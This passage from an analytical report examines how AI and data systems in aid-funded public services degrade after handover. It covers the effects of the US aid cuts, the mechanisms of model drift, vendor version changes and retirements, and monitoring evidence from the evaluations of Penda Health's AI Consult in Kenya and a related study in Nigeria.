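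HISP's survey was informal, and the article gives neither the questions nor the number of replies. HISP also depends on grants for this software and was asking for more, so it had a reason to emphasise the software's resilience. By contrast, a February 2025 survey by the Health Data Collaborative found only a third of the reported systems fully operational. But 90% of its 79 respondents came from outside government, and many were presumably describing their own projects. The two surveys are compatible if donors' separate systems failed and ministries' own systems mostly kept running.

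A system can also be online without receiving complete data. HISP found places where tuberculosis data collection had stopped because US project funds had paid the staff, and others where the core technical team was on furlough. Even before the cuts, many clinics reported irregularly. *Data quality assessment of maternal and newborn indicators* covers 22,166 facilities in five African countries up to 2023, and only 26% of them had reported every month they were supposed to. In Kenya, 14% had. A national system that survives a donor's departure may therefore be a poor substitute for the donor's own reporting.

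### Clinics without clerks or internet

The loss of staff is better documented. PEPFAR's figures show 62,541 fewer health workers serving patients directly in 2025 than in 2024, a fall of 24%. Technical, professional and data staff fell by 13,441, or 16%.

In Malawi, more than 4,500 people working for partner organisations in the HIV programme lost their jobs. SHIFT's *Healthcare provider perspectives on clinic operations in Malawi* (2026) reports on 23 interviews at eight facilities between December 2025 and February 2026. Five of the facilities had gone back to entering data by hand after disruption to the electronic records, and the backlog was still a problem about a year after the freeze. All eight had stopped tracing patients who missed appointments, apart from a few calls that staff made with their own phone credit. This harms the data as well as the care, because the clinics cannot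 tell which missing patients have died and which have moved away.

A health worker in Blantyre said the partner's staff disappeared without any transition, leaving colleagues with unfamiliar work. Many of the staff later returned, but on uncertain contracts. Five facilities then began pairing ministry employees with partner staff so that the employees could learn the work, though this would have been much more useful in 2024, before the cuts.

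A clinic can also keep its software and its clerk but lose the internet connection it needs to report. For *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions*, Tantum, Anderson and colleagues (2026) visited 34 facilities in Zambia in April and May 2025 and surveyed 330 workers. Staff at 24 facilities reported changes due to the cuts. USAID had paid for the internet at some of the facilities, and several workers said it had recently been disconnected. A records clerk at a small rural hospital struggled to work with the records after the Starlink connection stopped, and a worker at one facility said poor internet delayed its reports. Tantum and colleagues chose the facilities by hand, so their figures do not describe Zambia as a whole, and they did not check whether the cuts had caused each change.

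*Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (Brazier, Duda and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in a mid-2025 survey of 76 HIV clinics and programmes in 32 countries. A third reported staff shortages or layoffs, a third had suspended patient tracing, and 21% had trouble managing patient records. Most were urban sites in a research network, and small rural clinics may have fared worse.

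### What outsiders could no longer see

Donors' databases also let outsiders check on a programme. When PEPFAR's public platform went offline, the HIV prevention group AVAC (2025) had to estimate figures for late 2024 from past growth. *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar, 2026) explains that the platform later returned without any programme results for the 2025 fiscal year. The State Department released the first official results on 17 April 2026, covering only the fourth quarter, July to September 2025. It said it had more confidence that that quarter's data were complete, because reporting problems made the earlier quarters hard to interpret.

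The earlier quarters are hard to interpret, but the disruption happened during them. Anyone comparing July to September 2024 with the same months of 2025 sees a fall of about 1% in people on treatment and misses what happened in between. Honermann and colleagues could study the missing quarters only because all four had appeared on a PEPFAR development dashboard in January 2026, apparently by accident. For the quarter they could compare, the dashboard and official versions differed at only 132 sites, all in South Africa. In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress asked for the other quarters and for regular facility-level data in future.

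Changes to the reporting rules made the official figures even harder to interpret. PEPFAR stopped collecting some figures, including those on the groups at highest risk, and made others optional. The reported number of girls and young women completing its DREAMS prevention programme fell by 86%. Kates and colleagues point out that PEPFAR had scaled the programme back but had also stopped requiring partners to report on it, so the true fall is unknown.

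The freeze also halted the Demographic and Health Surveys, which USAID co-funded. Since 1984 the surveys had sent interviewers to households in more than 90 countries, reaching people who never visit a clinic and so never appear in its records. *When health data go dark* (Khaki, Molenaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in spring 2025 Malawi, Zimbabwe, Zambia and Nigeria had collected their data but not yet released the full results, and that surveys in Uganda and Ethiopia were under way when the money stopped. Kenya's survey stopped too, according to Muchangi. Staff in the US could no longer approve new users of the existing data. Khaki and colleagues, who rely on the surveys for their own work, note that the loss also makes it harder to measure how the aid cuts affected people's health.

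The cuts also weakened checks on how aid was spent. In February 2025 USAID's inspector general, its official watchdog, warned that the agency's oversight controls were "largely nonoperational". About $8.2 billion in humanitarian money was committed but unspent, Defense One (2025) reported, and the inspector general lost the job the day after the warning. The freeze had also suspended every contract for third-party monitoring, according to KVIA. These contracts pay outside organisations to check on humanitarian aid in dangerous places, such as Somalia and Syria. The monitors and the projects they checked had the same funder, so the freeze stopped both. An AI project that pays its independent evaluator out of the project grant has the same weakness.

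## How does an AI system fail after handover if nobody changes it?

An AI system can become less accurate after the team that checked it has left, even if nobody touches the code, because the people, forms, diseases and regulations around it change. A trained model is a fixed rule for turning inputs, such as the answers on a claim form, into a score. Its developers derived the rule from past cases, and the model applies it to new cases even when they differ from the old ones.

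*Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the inputs may look the same as before but no longer imply the same thing about the person. The two are often hard to tell apart in practice because both can happen at once.

### Changed inputs

Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues trained a model on the phone records of 505 people in Haiti to predict their wealth, as measured by possessions such as fridges and televisions. In 2018 the model explained 19% of the variation in wealth. Two years later it explained 13% for the same people. One likely reason is that people had moved to apps such as WhatsApp, whose calls and messages do not show up as such in the operator's records. The pandemic had also changed when and where people used their phones, and some households had become richer or poorer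 relative to others.

The old model's loss of 15–30% is relative to its own performance in 2018. The paper's abstract gives it as a loss compared with a model trained on the newer data, but that model explained only 10% of the variation, less than the old model's 13%. With 505 people, the difference may be chance, but it is a reason to doubt that retraining will always restore a model's lost performance.

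A clinic that replaces a broken X-ray machine may make its tuberculosis software less accurate without knowing it, because the new machine can change the images the software receives. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* found that the accuracy of some products depended on the X-ray machine.

Inputs can also become out of date as people's lives change. Many poor countries choose who gets aid with a proxy means test, a formula that predicts poverty from visible facts such as the number of rooms in a house. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, measured how these tests lose accuracy over time, using national surveys from four African countries over ten years. Even with fresh data, the error rate averaged 42.4%, counting both poor households left out and better-off ones let in. It rose by 1.7 percentage points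 for every year without an update. Programmes typically update their data every five to eight years, which on this trend would raise the error rate to between 51% and 56%.

About three-quarters of the decline came from out-of-date information about households, and about a quarter came from the formula. A family may have had two more children or lost its tin roof since it was interviewed, but the register still holds the old answers. An agency that can fund only one kind of maintenance should therefore probably re-interview households rather than hire a data scientist to update the formula. Aiken and colleagues weighed the cost of surveys against the cost of misdirected benefits and concluded that most programmes should update both the register and the formula every one to three years.

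### The same answers, a different truth

Concept drift is harder to notice. Suppose a benefits office scores families by their housing, schooling and possessions, and food prices then double. The families' scores stay the same because they still have the same walls, school certificates and radios, but many can no longer afford to eat properly.

National poverty estimates have failed in a similar way. Low-income countries measure household consumption in full only about once every seven years, so statisticians train a model on the last full survey and apply it to shorter surveys. In the World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*, Nobuo Yoshida and two colleagues tested four kinds of model, from linear regression to deep learning. In Uganda, poverty rose from 18.5% to 21.9% after the COVID-19 lockdowns, but the models predicted a fall. In Afghanistan, it rose from 38.3% to 54.5% over five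 years, but the models' predictions ranged from 34% to 43%.

Good test results before handover offer limited protection against later failure. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes a competition in which participants predicted poverty from survey data. They could check their models against surveys from 2015–2018, but the final ranking depended on hidden data from 2022. Models using standard household facts often implied that poverty had fallen when it had risen. Nearly half the participants also failed to submit their best model for the 2022 data, because small advantages on the earlier surveys often vanished.

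Both exercises concern national rates, and a model that gets the national rate wrong may still rank families in roughly the right order. But rankings also become less accurate over time. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes a study by Hillebrecht and colleagues in Burkina Faso, where a proxy means test was at first better at identifying poor households than the villagers' own rankings. Both became less accurate, but the test did so faster, and after a year the villagers' rankings were better. One reason was that the villagers had implicitly given weight to traits that predicted future poverty.

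### Rarer cases and more false alarms

A model can also become less useful when a disease or a type of fraud becomes rarer, even if it recognises each case as well as ever. Suppose a screening tool flags 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 90% of people who don't (its specificity). If the share of people who have the disease (its prevalence) falls from 10% to 2%, the share of flagged people who actually have it falls from 50% to about 16%.

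| Per 1,000 people screened | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Have it, and the tool flags them | 90 | 18 |
| Have it, but the tool misses them | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy, but the tool flags them | 90 | 98 |
| All flagged | 180 | 116 |
| Share of flagged people who have the disease | 50% | 16% |

The general formula, with prevalence written as *p*, is:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

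The tool is right about 90% of people in both columns, so a report on its overall accuracy would show no change. But a nurse who used to find the disease in half of flagged patients now finds it in about one in six, and she may start to ignore the flags. If prevalence instead rises from 2% to 10%, a larger share of flags are correct, but the number of missed patients grows fivefold. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may change if the remaining cases are milder and harder to spot.

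Low prevalence is normal in screening. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) covers 9,912 people screened in a rural South African district, of whom 99 had laboratory-confirmed TB. When the software was set to catch about as many cases as a senior radiologist, fewer than 4% of the flagged people with a laboratory result had TB. The radiologist's figure was about 5%, so false positives far outnumber true ones for human readers too.

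### Answers that arrive late or not at all

These changes are hard to detect because an agency seldom learns the right answer for every case promptly. A benefits office may not know that a fraud flag was wrong until an appeal succeeds a year later. A TB patient whom the software missed may come back months later or go to another hospital. By the time the agency can count the errors, the model may have been making them for a year.

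Data about the people affected, such as their race, can also arrive after the outcomes. *Bias Delayed* (2025) finds that a delay in race data distorts early checks for unequal treatment, and that standard methods of filling in the missing data help little. An agency that checks its model for bias every quarter could be reassured by figures that change once the late records come in.

In many cases nobody learns whether the model was right, because its own output determines who gets checked. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used data from a screening campaign in Ho Chi Minh City that X-rayed 30,135 people. Only 3,231 of them had a sputum test, mostly because a radiologist had seen signs of TB. The other 27,000 or so have no laboratory result to compare with the software's score.

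When software takes over the radiologist's job, the clinic tests mainly the people the software flags. It can then work out how many flagged patients have TB, but not how many people with TB it sent home. In the table above, the ten missed patients would not appear in the records. The agency can estimate their number only if it also tests a random sample of the people the software cleared.

### A model that changes its own evidence

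Decisions based on a model also change the data that people later use to judge it. Suppose a fraud model gives seasonal workers high scores, so investigators spend most of their time on seasonal workers. They find some fraud, as they probably would in any group they examined that closely, and little elsewhere because they hardly look. The office's records then seem to confirm the model. If an engineer retrains the model on those records, investigators will spend even more of their time on seasonal workers.

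Successful treatment can make a model's correct warnings look like false alarms. For example, aspirin can lower the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, in women at high risk. If doctors prescribe it whenever a model gives a high score, fewer of those women fall ill. An engineer who retrained the model on the new records without accounting for the aspirin would teach it to give lower scores to the women who need treatment most.

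Feedback can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. To tell which has happened, an analyst needs to know what staff did after each score, as well as the score itself and how the case ended. The deploying team may have kept that record for its own evaluation and stopped when the evaluation ended. Even with good records, the problem is not settled. Rao and colleagues describe a workshop where a participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the monitoring of drift, and they list this question among the barriers still to overcome.

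### New rules

An unchanged system can start giving wrong answers when a government changes the rules. If a ministry raises the income limit for child benefit, a model trained on earlier decisions will continue to mark families with incomes between the old and new limits as ineligible. Similarly, a clinic's chatbot may continue to suggest one drug for an infection after a new guideline recommends another.

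Failures caused by a rule change should be the easiest to prevent, since the change has a date and somebody in government decided on it. But the official who drafts the rule may not know that a model depends on it, especially if the only people who understood the connection worked for the implementer. The agency's test cases also need updating. If they still contain the right answers under the old rules, a model that follows the new ones will appear to have become worse.

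### Software that the provider replaces

An agency that changes nothing may still end up with a different model from the one it tested. Fehr and colleagues ran the same X-rays through three successive versions of CAD4TB, which scores each image from 0 to 100. The versions were about equally good at separating people with TB from those without it, but their scores were distributed differently. If a programme had sent everyone scoring above 40 for a sputum test, version 5 would have missed 20% of the confirmed cases and led to tests for 27% of the people screened. Version 6 would have missed 11% and led to tests for 46%, and version 7 would have missed 33% and led to tests for 10%. Manufacturers of such software regarded the changes between versions as proprietary, so users could not tell from the documentation whether an update required a new threshold.

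Codlin and colleagues later found a similar problem in another product when they compared two versions of Lunit's TB software. The newer version was slightly better by the usual overall measure, but at the threshold chosen for the old version, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. A programme that kept the threshold would have done 36% more laboratory tests to find 7% more cases. Raising the threshold from 0.217 to 0.480 roughly restored the earlier performance.

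The repair is to change one number, the threshold, but choosing the new value takes stored X-rays with known test results and someone to run them through the new version. *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* warns that some sites lack the data and resources to choose their own thresholds. The implementer may well have chosen the original threshold, and the agency's staff may not know that anyone had to choose it.

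General-purpose models change faster, and providers eventually switch them off. In November 2026, OpenAI listed 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the last two dated versions of GPT-4o available to software developers. It had given three months' notice, on 14 October, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) shut down along with the underlying model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also listed 30 November 2026 as the closing date for Evals, the company's platform for testing models. An agency whose implementer had left its test cases there needed to move them before then.

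Staff who use a chatbot directly may get even less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available to developers for now.

Microsoft, which sells many of the same models through its cloud service, normally retires a model 18 months after launch and allows no extensions. If an implementer started using a model on its launch day, ran a one-year pilot and then left, the agency would have six months before the model was retired. Depending on a setting, the service then either switches the agency to a newer model automatically or the tool stops working. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved standard users of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. A later Microsoft schedule gives 1 October as the retirement date for the same two versions, presumably for other types of service, so an agency has to know how it accesses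 a model as well as which model it uses.

Microsoft emails a warning to the subscription owner at least 60 days before it retires a model. If the implementer opened the account, the warning may go to someone who has moved on to another country. For a benefits office with a workable paper procedure, a tool that stops is probably safer than one that changes unannounced, because everyone notices when it stops. A busy clinic that depends on the tool might reasonably prefer the automatic upgrade if somebody tests the new model first.

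### What can an agency detect without correct answers?

Since correct answers are scarce, many teams monitor the inputs instead. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares recent cases with those from a baseline period. An analyst divides an input into bands, such as age groups, and calculates:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (n_i - b_i)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n_i}{b_i}\right)$$

Here *b* is the share of baseline cases in each band and *n* is the share of recent ones. By a convention from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. A clerk can do the calculation in a spreadsheet without knowing the correct answer for each case.

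The index works well for detecting broken forms. If a redesigned form raises the share of claims with a blank field from 2% to 20%, the index is 0.45, far above the threshold for a large change. But the fall in prevalence worked out above would barely change the index. The share of patients flagged drops from 18% to 11.6%, which gives an index of only 0.03, although the flags have become much less reliable. Dividing the scores or the inputs more finely would raise the index, but never above about 0.14 as long as sick and healthy patients each look the way they did before.

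Concept drift may not show up in the inputs. In the Ugandan and Afghan surveys, housing, schooling and possessions hardly changed while poverty rose sharply. The index would probably have shown little change in Uganda, even though the models were failing there. It can also raise a false alarm. When Rwanda's economy grew between 2005/6 and 2010/11, the same household indicators improved along with living standards. The index would probably have shown a change, although all four types of model still estimated poverty well.

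Applying the index to the model's scores as well as its inputs catches some problems that the inputs alone would miss. When Lunit's software changed, the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 on identical X-rays, for which an input index would have been zero. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for using formal statistical criteria to decide when a change calls for intervention, which is sounder than a rule of thumb. But no test of the inputs or scores alone can establish how many decisions were wrong, so a large index is a reason to recheck some cases, and a small one is only weak evidence that the system is working properly.

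### Would a newer model remove the problem?

Much of the evidence on decay comes from simple formulas and older image software. Today's far more capable models help with some of this decay.

| Route to failure | What a stronger model can improve | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | It copes better with blank fields, new layouts and unfamiliar images. | It has no access to facts missing from an old register. |
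| Changed relation to the truth | It can use more kinds of evidence, if staff collect them. | It cannot detect a change that its inputs do not reflect. |
| Changed prevalence | It raises fewer false alarms. | The share of flags that are right still falls as cases get rarer. |
| Late or selective outcomes | Nothing directly. | Nobody learns about errors in cases that nobody checks. |
| Feedback | It may help analysts look for suspicious patterns. | Decisions still shape the records. |
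| New rules | It can apply a new rulebook without retraining. | Someone has to supply the rulebook and update the tests. |
| Provider updates and retirement | Nothing, since a stronger model is often the replacement. | Staff must retest the system and may need a new threshold. |

If sensitivity and specificity were both 99%, the share of correct flags would fall from 92% to 67% when prevalence dropped from 10% to 2%. If both were 90%, it would fall from 50% to 16%. Even with the more accurate system, an office that treated every flag as proof would be wrong about a third of the people it accused at 2% prevalence.

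Missing information matters more than the type of model. The World Bank comparison did not include large language models, but its argument applies to them too. A language model with access to the news might well infer that poverty had risen in Uganda during the lockdowns, but it could not tell from a family's walls and school certificates whether that family had stopped buying meat. When Yoshida and colleagues added facts that change quickly, such as whether a household had eaten meat or sugar in the past week, ordinary linear regression estimated poverty at 21.2% in Uganda, within a percentage point of the true rate, and at 53.3% in Afghanistan, where the true rate was 54.5%. Adding a few survey questions improved the estimates more than switching from linear regression to deep learning, but someone still has to visit the households to ask them.

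## What did close monitoring find in Kenyan clinics?

Few AI tools in ordinary clinics have been checked as much as AI Consult, which reviews clinicians' notes at Penda Health in Kenya. Penda is a private social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. The officers type their notes into an electronic record, and AI Consult sends them, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which looks for mistakes.

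Penda developed the tool with the supplier of its records system, and its own clinicians use it. Penda is therefore both implementer and user, and has never left. The case gives an idea of how much work an agency would have to take over from a conscientious implementer.

### Two reviews of the first version

In the first version of the tool, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team soon drew 100 cases at random and scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 outputs scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3. The notes in the remaining case lacked enough detail to judge the output. The team found no harmful output, which gave Penda the confidence to develop the tool further.

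A larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was less reassuring. A panel of Kenyan physicians assessed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), most often an inappropriate medicine or a missing diagnosis. In 67 of these, the clinician seemed to have followed the advice at least in part. The model also misread local shorthand, for example taking "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition".

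If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, Penda's audit should have found about eight, so chance is unlikely to explain why it found none. The two groups of reviewers probably defined harm differently. The physicians classed 78 of the 115 cases as minor, and a later check found that many of the 37 major ones were judgement calls, often because the model had failed to object to a mistake already in the notes. Penda's quality team followed up the cases and found no patient hurt by the advice. An agency that relied only on the first audit would still have been too confident.

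Clinicians' ratings of the tool gave almost no warning of the problems they described in interviews. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses between February and October 2024, and that 99.5% of these ratings were thumbs up. In interviews, clinicians said that the tool recommended medicines they could not get in Kenya and mistook a cough syrup for an antibiotic.

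### Alerts, shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

Clinicians used the first version in only about 60% of visits even at its peak, and they often disregarded good advice. The second version, from January 2025, therefore runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a key part of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medication. It responds with one of three colours.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | Visits with a diagnostic error |
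|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A check mark | 20.5% |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell to click or ignore | 35.3% |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up to acknowledge before continuing | 46.2% |

The last column comes from independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits in 2025, grouped by the final colour for the diagnosis. The colours gave some information about diagnostic errors, but one in five visits that ended in green still had one. Errors in the choice of tests occurred in about 30% of visits, whatever the colour.

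Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, it ran in shadow mode, which logs the model's responses but doesn't show them to the clinician. This lets an analyst count the alerts that clinicians would have received and compare the two groups, but nobody reads the logged warnings in time to act on them. One patient in the shadow group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the model had logged several red alerts recommending closer examination. An agency that uses shadow mode for long should probably have somebody read the most serious alerts the same day.

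Penda's managers could look up the notes, the colours and the final record for more than 8,000 model calls a day. That was too many to read, so they tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the notes was red. Suppose a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and gets a red alert. If she removes the drug, the model checks the notes again and will probably return green or yellow. If she dismisses the alert and changes nothing, the visit counts as left in red.

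A high rate can mean that clinicians do not see the alerts, do not read them or disagree with them. Penda's staff could not tell which from the rate alone, so they also had to read alerts and talk to clinicians.

### Three faults, found in three ways

Penda's testers found the first fault before launch. If a red alert about an earlier part of the notes appeared while a clinician was typing, acknowledging it triggered a check of the unfinished section. The model flagged the gaps with another red alert, and the cycle repeated. Engineers changed the trigger so that closing an alert no longer counted as finishing a section.

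The second fault appeared only in live use. Penda's staff sat with clinicians at every clinic and noticed that many were getting feedback too late to use it. Response times had risen sharply as the number of simultaneous calls increased, and the earlier tests had not reproduced that load. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. A chart of response times could also have revealed the delay, but only if someone had thought to make one.

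The third problem, found through the log, was that clinicians were missing or ignoring good advice. In the first month, the "left in red" rate was 35–40% among clinicians who could see the alerts and about the same among those who could not. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound. Some clinicians were writing up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine.

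Penda then chose respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, and told each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate among clinicians with the tool fell to 20%, while the shadow group stayed at 40%. The drop cannot be attributed to coaching alone, because Penda was also making the tool faster and more reliable. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end of the study, which suggests that some people need continued attention or were never persuaded.

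Staff could also report safety concerns directly, and they filed 12 reports in ten weeks. None concerned advice that had itself caused harm, but one concerned an infant who died after arriving with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts were not appearing reliably at the time and the system did not yet record acknowledgements. To investigate a death, the agency therefore needs a record of what appeared on the screen as well as a log of what the model produced.

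### Fewer errors in the notes

The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. After coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the month before coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance.

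OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who reviewed the visits. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though the reviewers did not know who had the tool, so there is some protection against bias. Physicians who reviewed the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* cautions that unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the results. The published figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool.

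These error counts are process measures, which describe what clinicians did or wrote. The study found much less evidence of better patient outcomes. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

### Did patients do better?

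A randomised trial from April to July 2025 tested the effect on patients more directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, chosen at random, across all 16 clinics. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died.

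Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the best estimate is that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23% (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). But the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

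Process measures again looked better than outcomes. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 records rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher when the clinician had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate, including 1.1% in the worst category. Clinicians followed the advice in full in only 19.5% of these cases and in part in another 57.3%.

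The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. One of them, Bilal Mateen of the health charity PATH, estimates in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the whole network would need roughly four months to reach that number, with a follow-up call to every patient. A district with three small clinics could wait years for an answer, by which time the provider would probably have replaced the model. Patient outcomes matter most, but an agency of that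 size cannot rely on them for early warning of moderate changes in quality.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Two accounts of the trial could leave readers with opposite impressions. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which it said was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave raw rates that were slightly worse with the tool, at 2.2% compared with 2.0% without it, corresponding to an odds ratio of 1.08.

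The most likely reason is that the two groups had very different mixes of clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians, and some clinicians saw far more patients than others. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients are generally sicker or more likely to come back, the raw total makes the tool look worse. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so one busy clinician with many failures does not dominate the result. The published article does not give failure rates by clinic, so readers cannot tell how much each kind of difference mattered.

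An invented example with two clinics shows how the direction can flip.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse in the total, because most patients in its group come from the clinic where more treatments fail anyway. A simple dashboard would probably show only the total, so a manager might switch off a useful tool. A harmful tool can just as easily look good if the clinics that use it most have the healthiest patients.

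Splitting the figures by clinic takes almost no work and would have exposed the problem in this example. But the real trial had only 196 failures across 16 clinics, or about six per clinic in each group. With numbers that small, a clinic's rate can double by chance. An agency also loses its comparison group once every clinician has the tool. It can then compare this year with last year, but a bad flu season or a new clinic in a poor district would change the rate too.

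Given the adjustment, the slightly higher raw rate is poor evidence of harm. The adjusted result does not prove that the tool works, because the confidence interval still includes no effect.

### When doctors see the same patients

Much of the favorable evidence from Penda comes from physicians reading notes. A study in Kano, Nigeria, gives reason to doubt whether reading notes is enough. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 visits at two private clinics. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

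The health workers liked the feedback. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. They reported a model error in only 0.5% of visits, perhaps because each report required a written explanation. When they left the study, however, more than half agreed that the feedback had contained errors.

The physicians who had met the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by about one percentage point, which could be chance. After the feedback, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary tract infections, with one positive result in each group. They dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which was a saving, but also one that would have been positive. The feedback did not significantly improve how well treatment matched the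 test results.

Academic physicians who only read the notes found a larger benefit. For 59 selected patients, they found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this by 16 percentage points. The clinic's physicians rated plans for the same patients and found a reduction of about four points, which could again be due to chance.

A reader of the notes cannot know what the health worker failed to ask or write down, so a model that makes notes more complete can impress the reader without helping the patient much. But the clinic's physicians may have been wrong. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure, and the academic physicians, who had more training, may have been better at judging the long-term risks.

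The Kano study was smaller than the Kenyan ones, used a different tool and took place outside malaria season. The health workers also knew that their plans would not affect treatment. The study's results do not refute Penda's, but they suggest changing the quality-control sample, the random set of finished cases that qualified people decide again. Reviewers who work only from notes may overrate an AI tool that improves notes. A physician who re-examines even a few of the patients, or orders a laboratory test, can catch what the notes leave out.

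### What happens when the coaches stop?

Penda is an unusually favourable place for an AI tool. It has used electronic records since 2017, has laboratories and pharmacies at its Nairobi clinics, and regularly audits its clinicians. Its own staff did the coaching and most of the daily monitoring, and the trial added research assistants, a physician panel and an independent safety board. A public clinic that took over the software would not get any of these people with it.

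Neither Penda study withdrew the coaching or monitoring to see what would happen. The trial added no special incentives to use the tool, but Penda's usual audits, peer review and feedback continued, so it doesn't show how clinicians would use the tool without them. The nearest evidence is the first month of the 2025 study, when clinicians had the tool but no coaching and left about as many visits in red as the shadow group. Results after coaching is withdrawn might be better than that, because the tool was also slow and unfamiliar in that first month.

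Some of the benefit might last after the coaches leave. During the study, the share of visits in which the model's first response on any part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but not in the shadow group. The clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the model flagged them. Nobody knows how long such habits last, and Obong'o and colleagues note that there is little research on what happens to care when a clinic loses a tool like this.

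The model cost about four cents per patient in the trial, not counting the engineers, coaches and reviewers. In their safety study, Agweyu and colleagues call for continuous monitoring but doubt that developers or clinics will do it unless a regulator requires it. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. The results apply only to GPT-4o, so a clinic would have to repeat at least some of the checks when OpenAI retires that model.

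Penda could test the effect of withdrawal fairly cheaply by stopping the coaching at a randomly chosen half of its clinics, continuing to log the alerts, and comparing the "left in red" rates after six months. Someone would still need to watch the safety reports, and coaching would need to resume if patients began to suffer.

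## Why did Robodebt run for years after its errors were reported?

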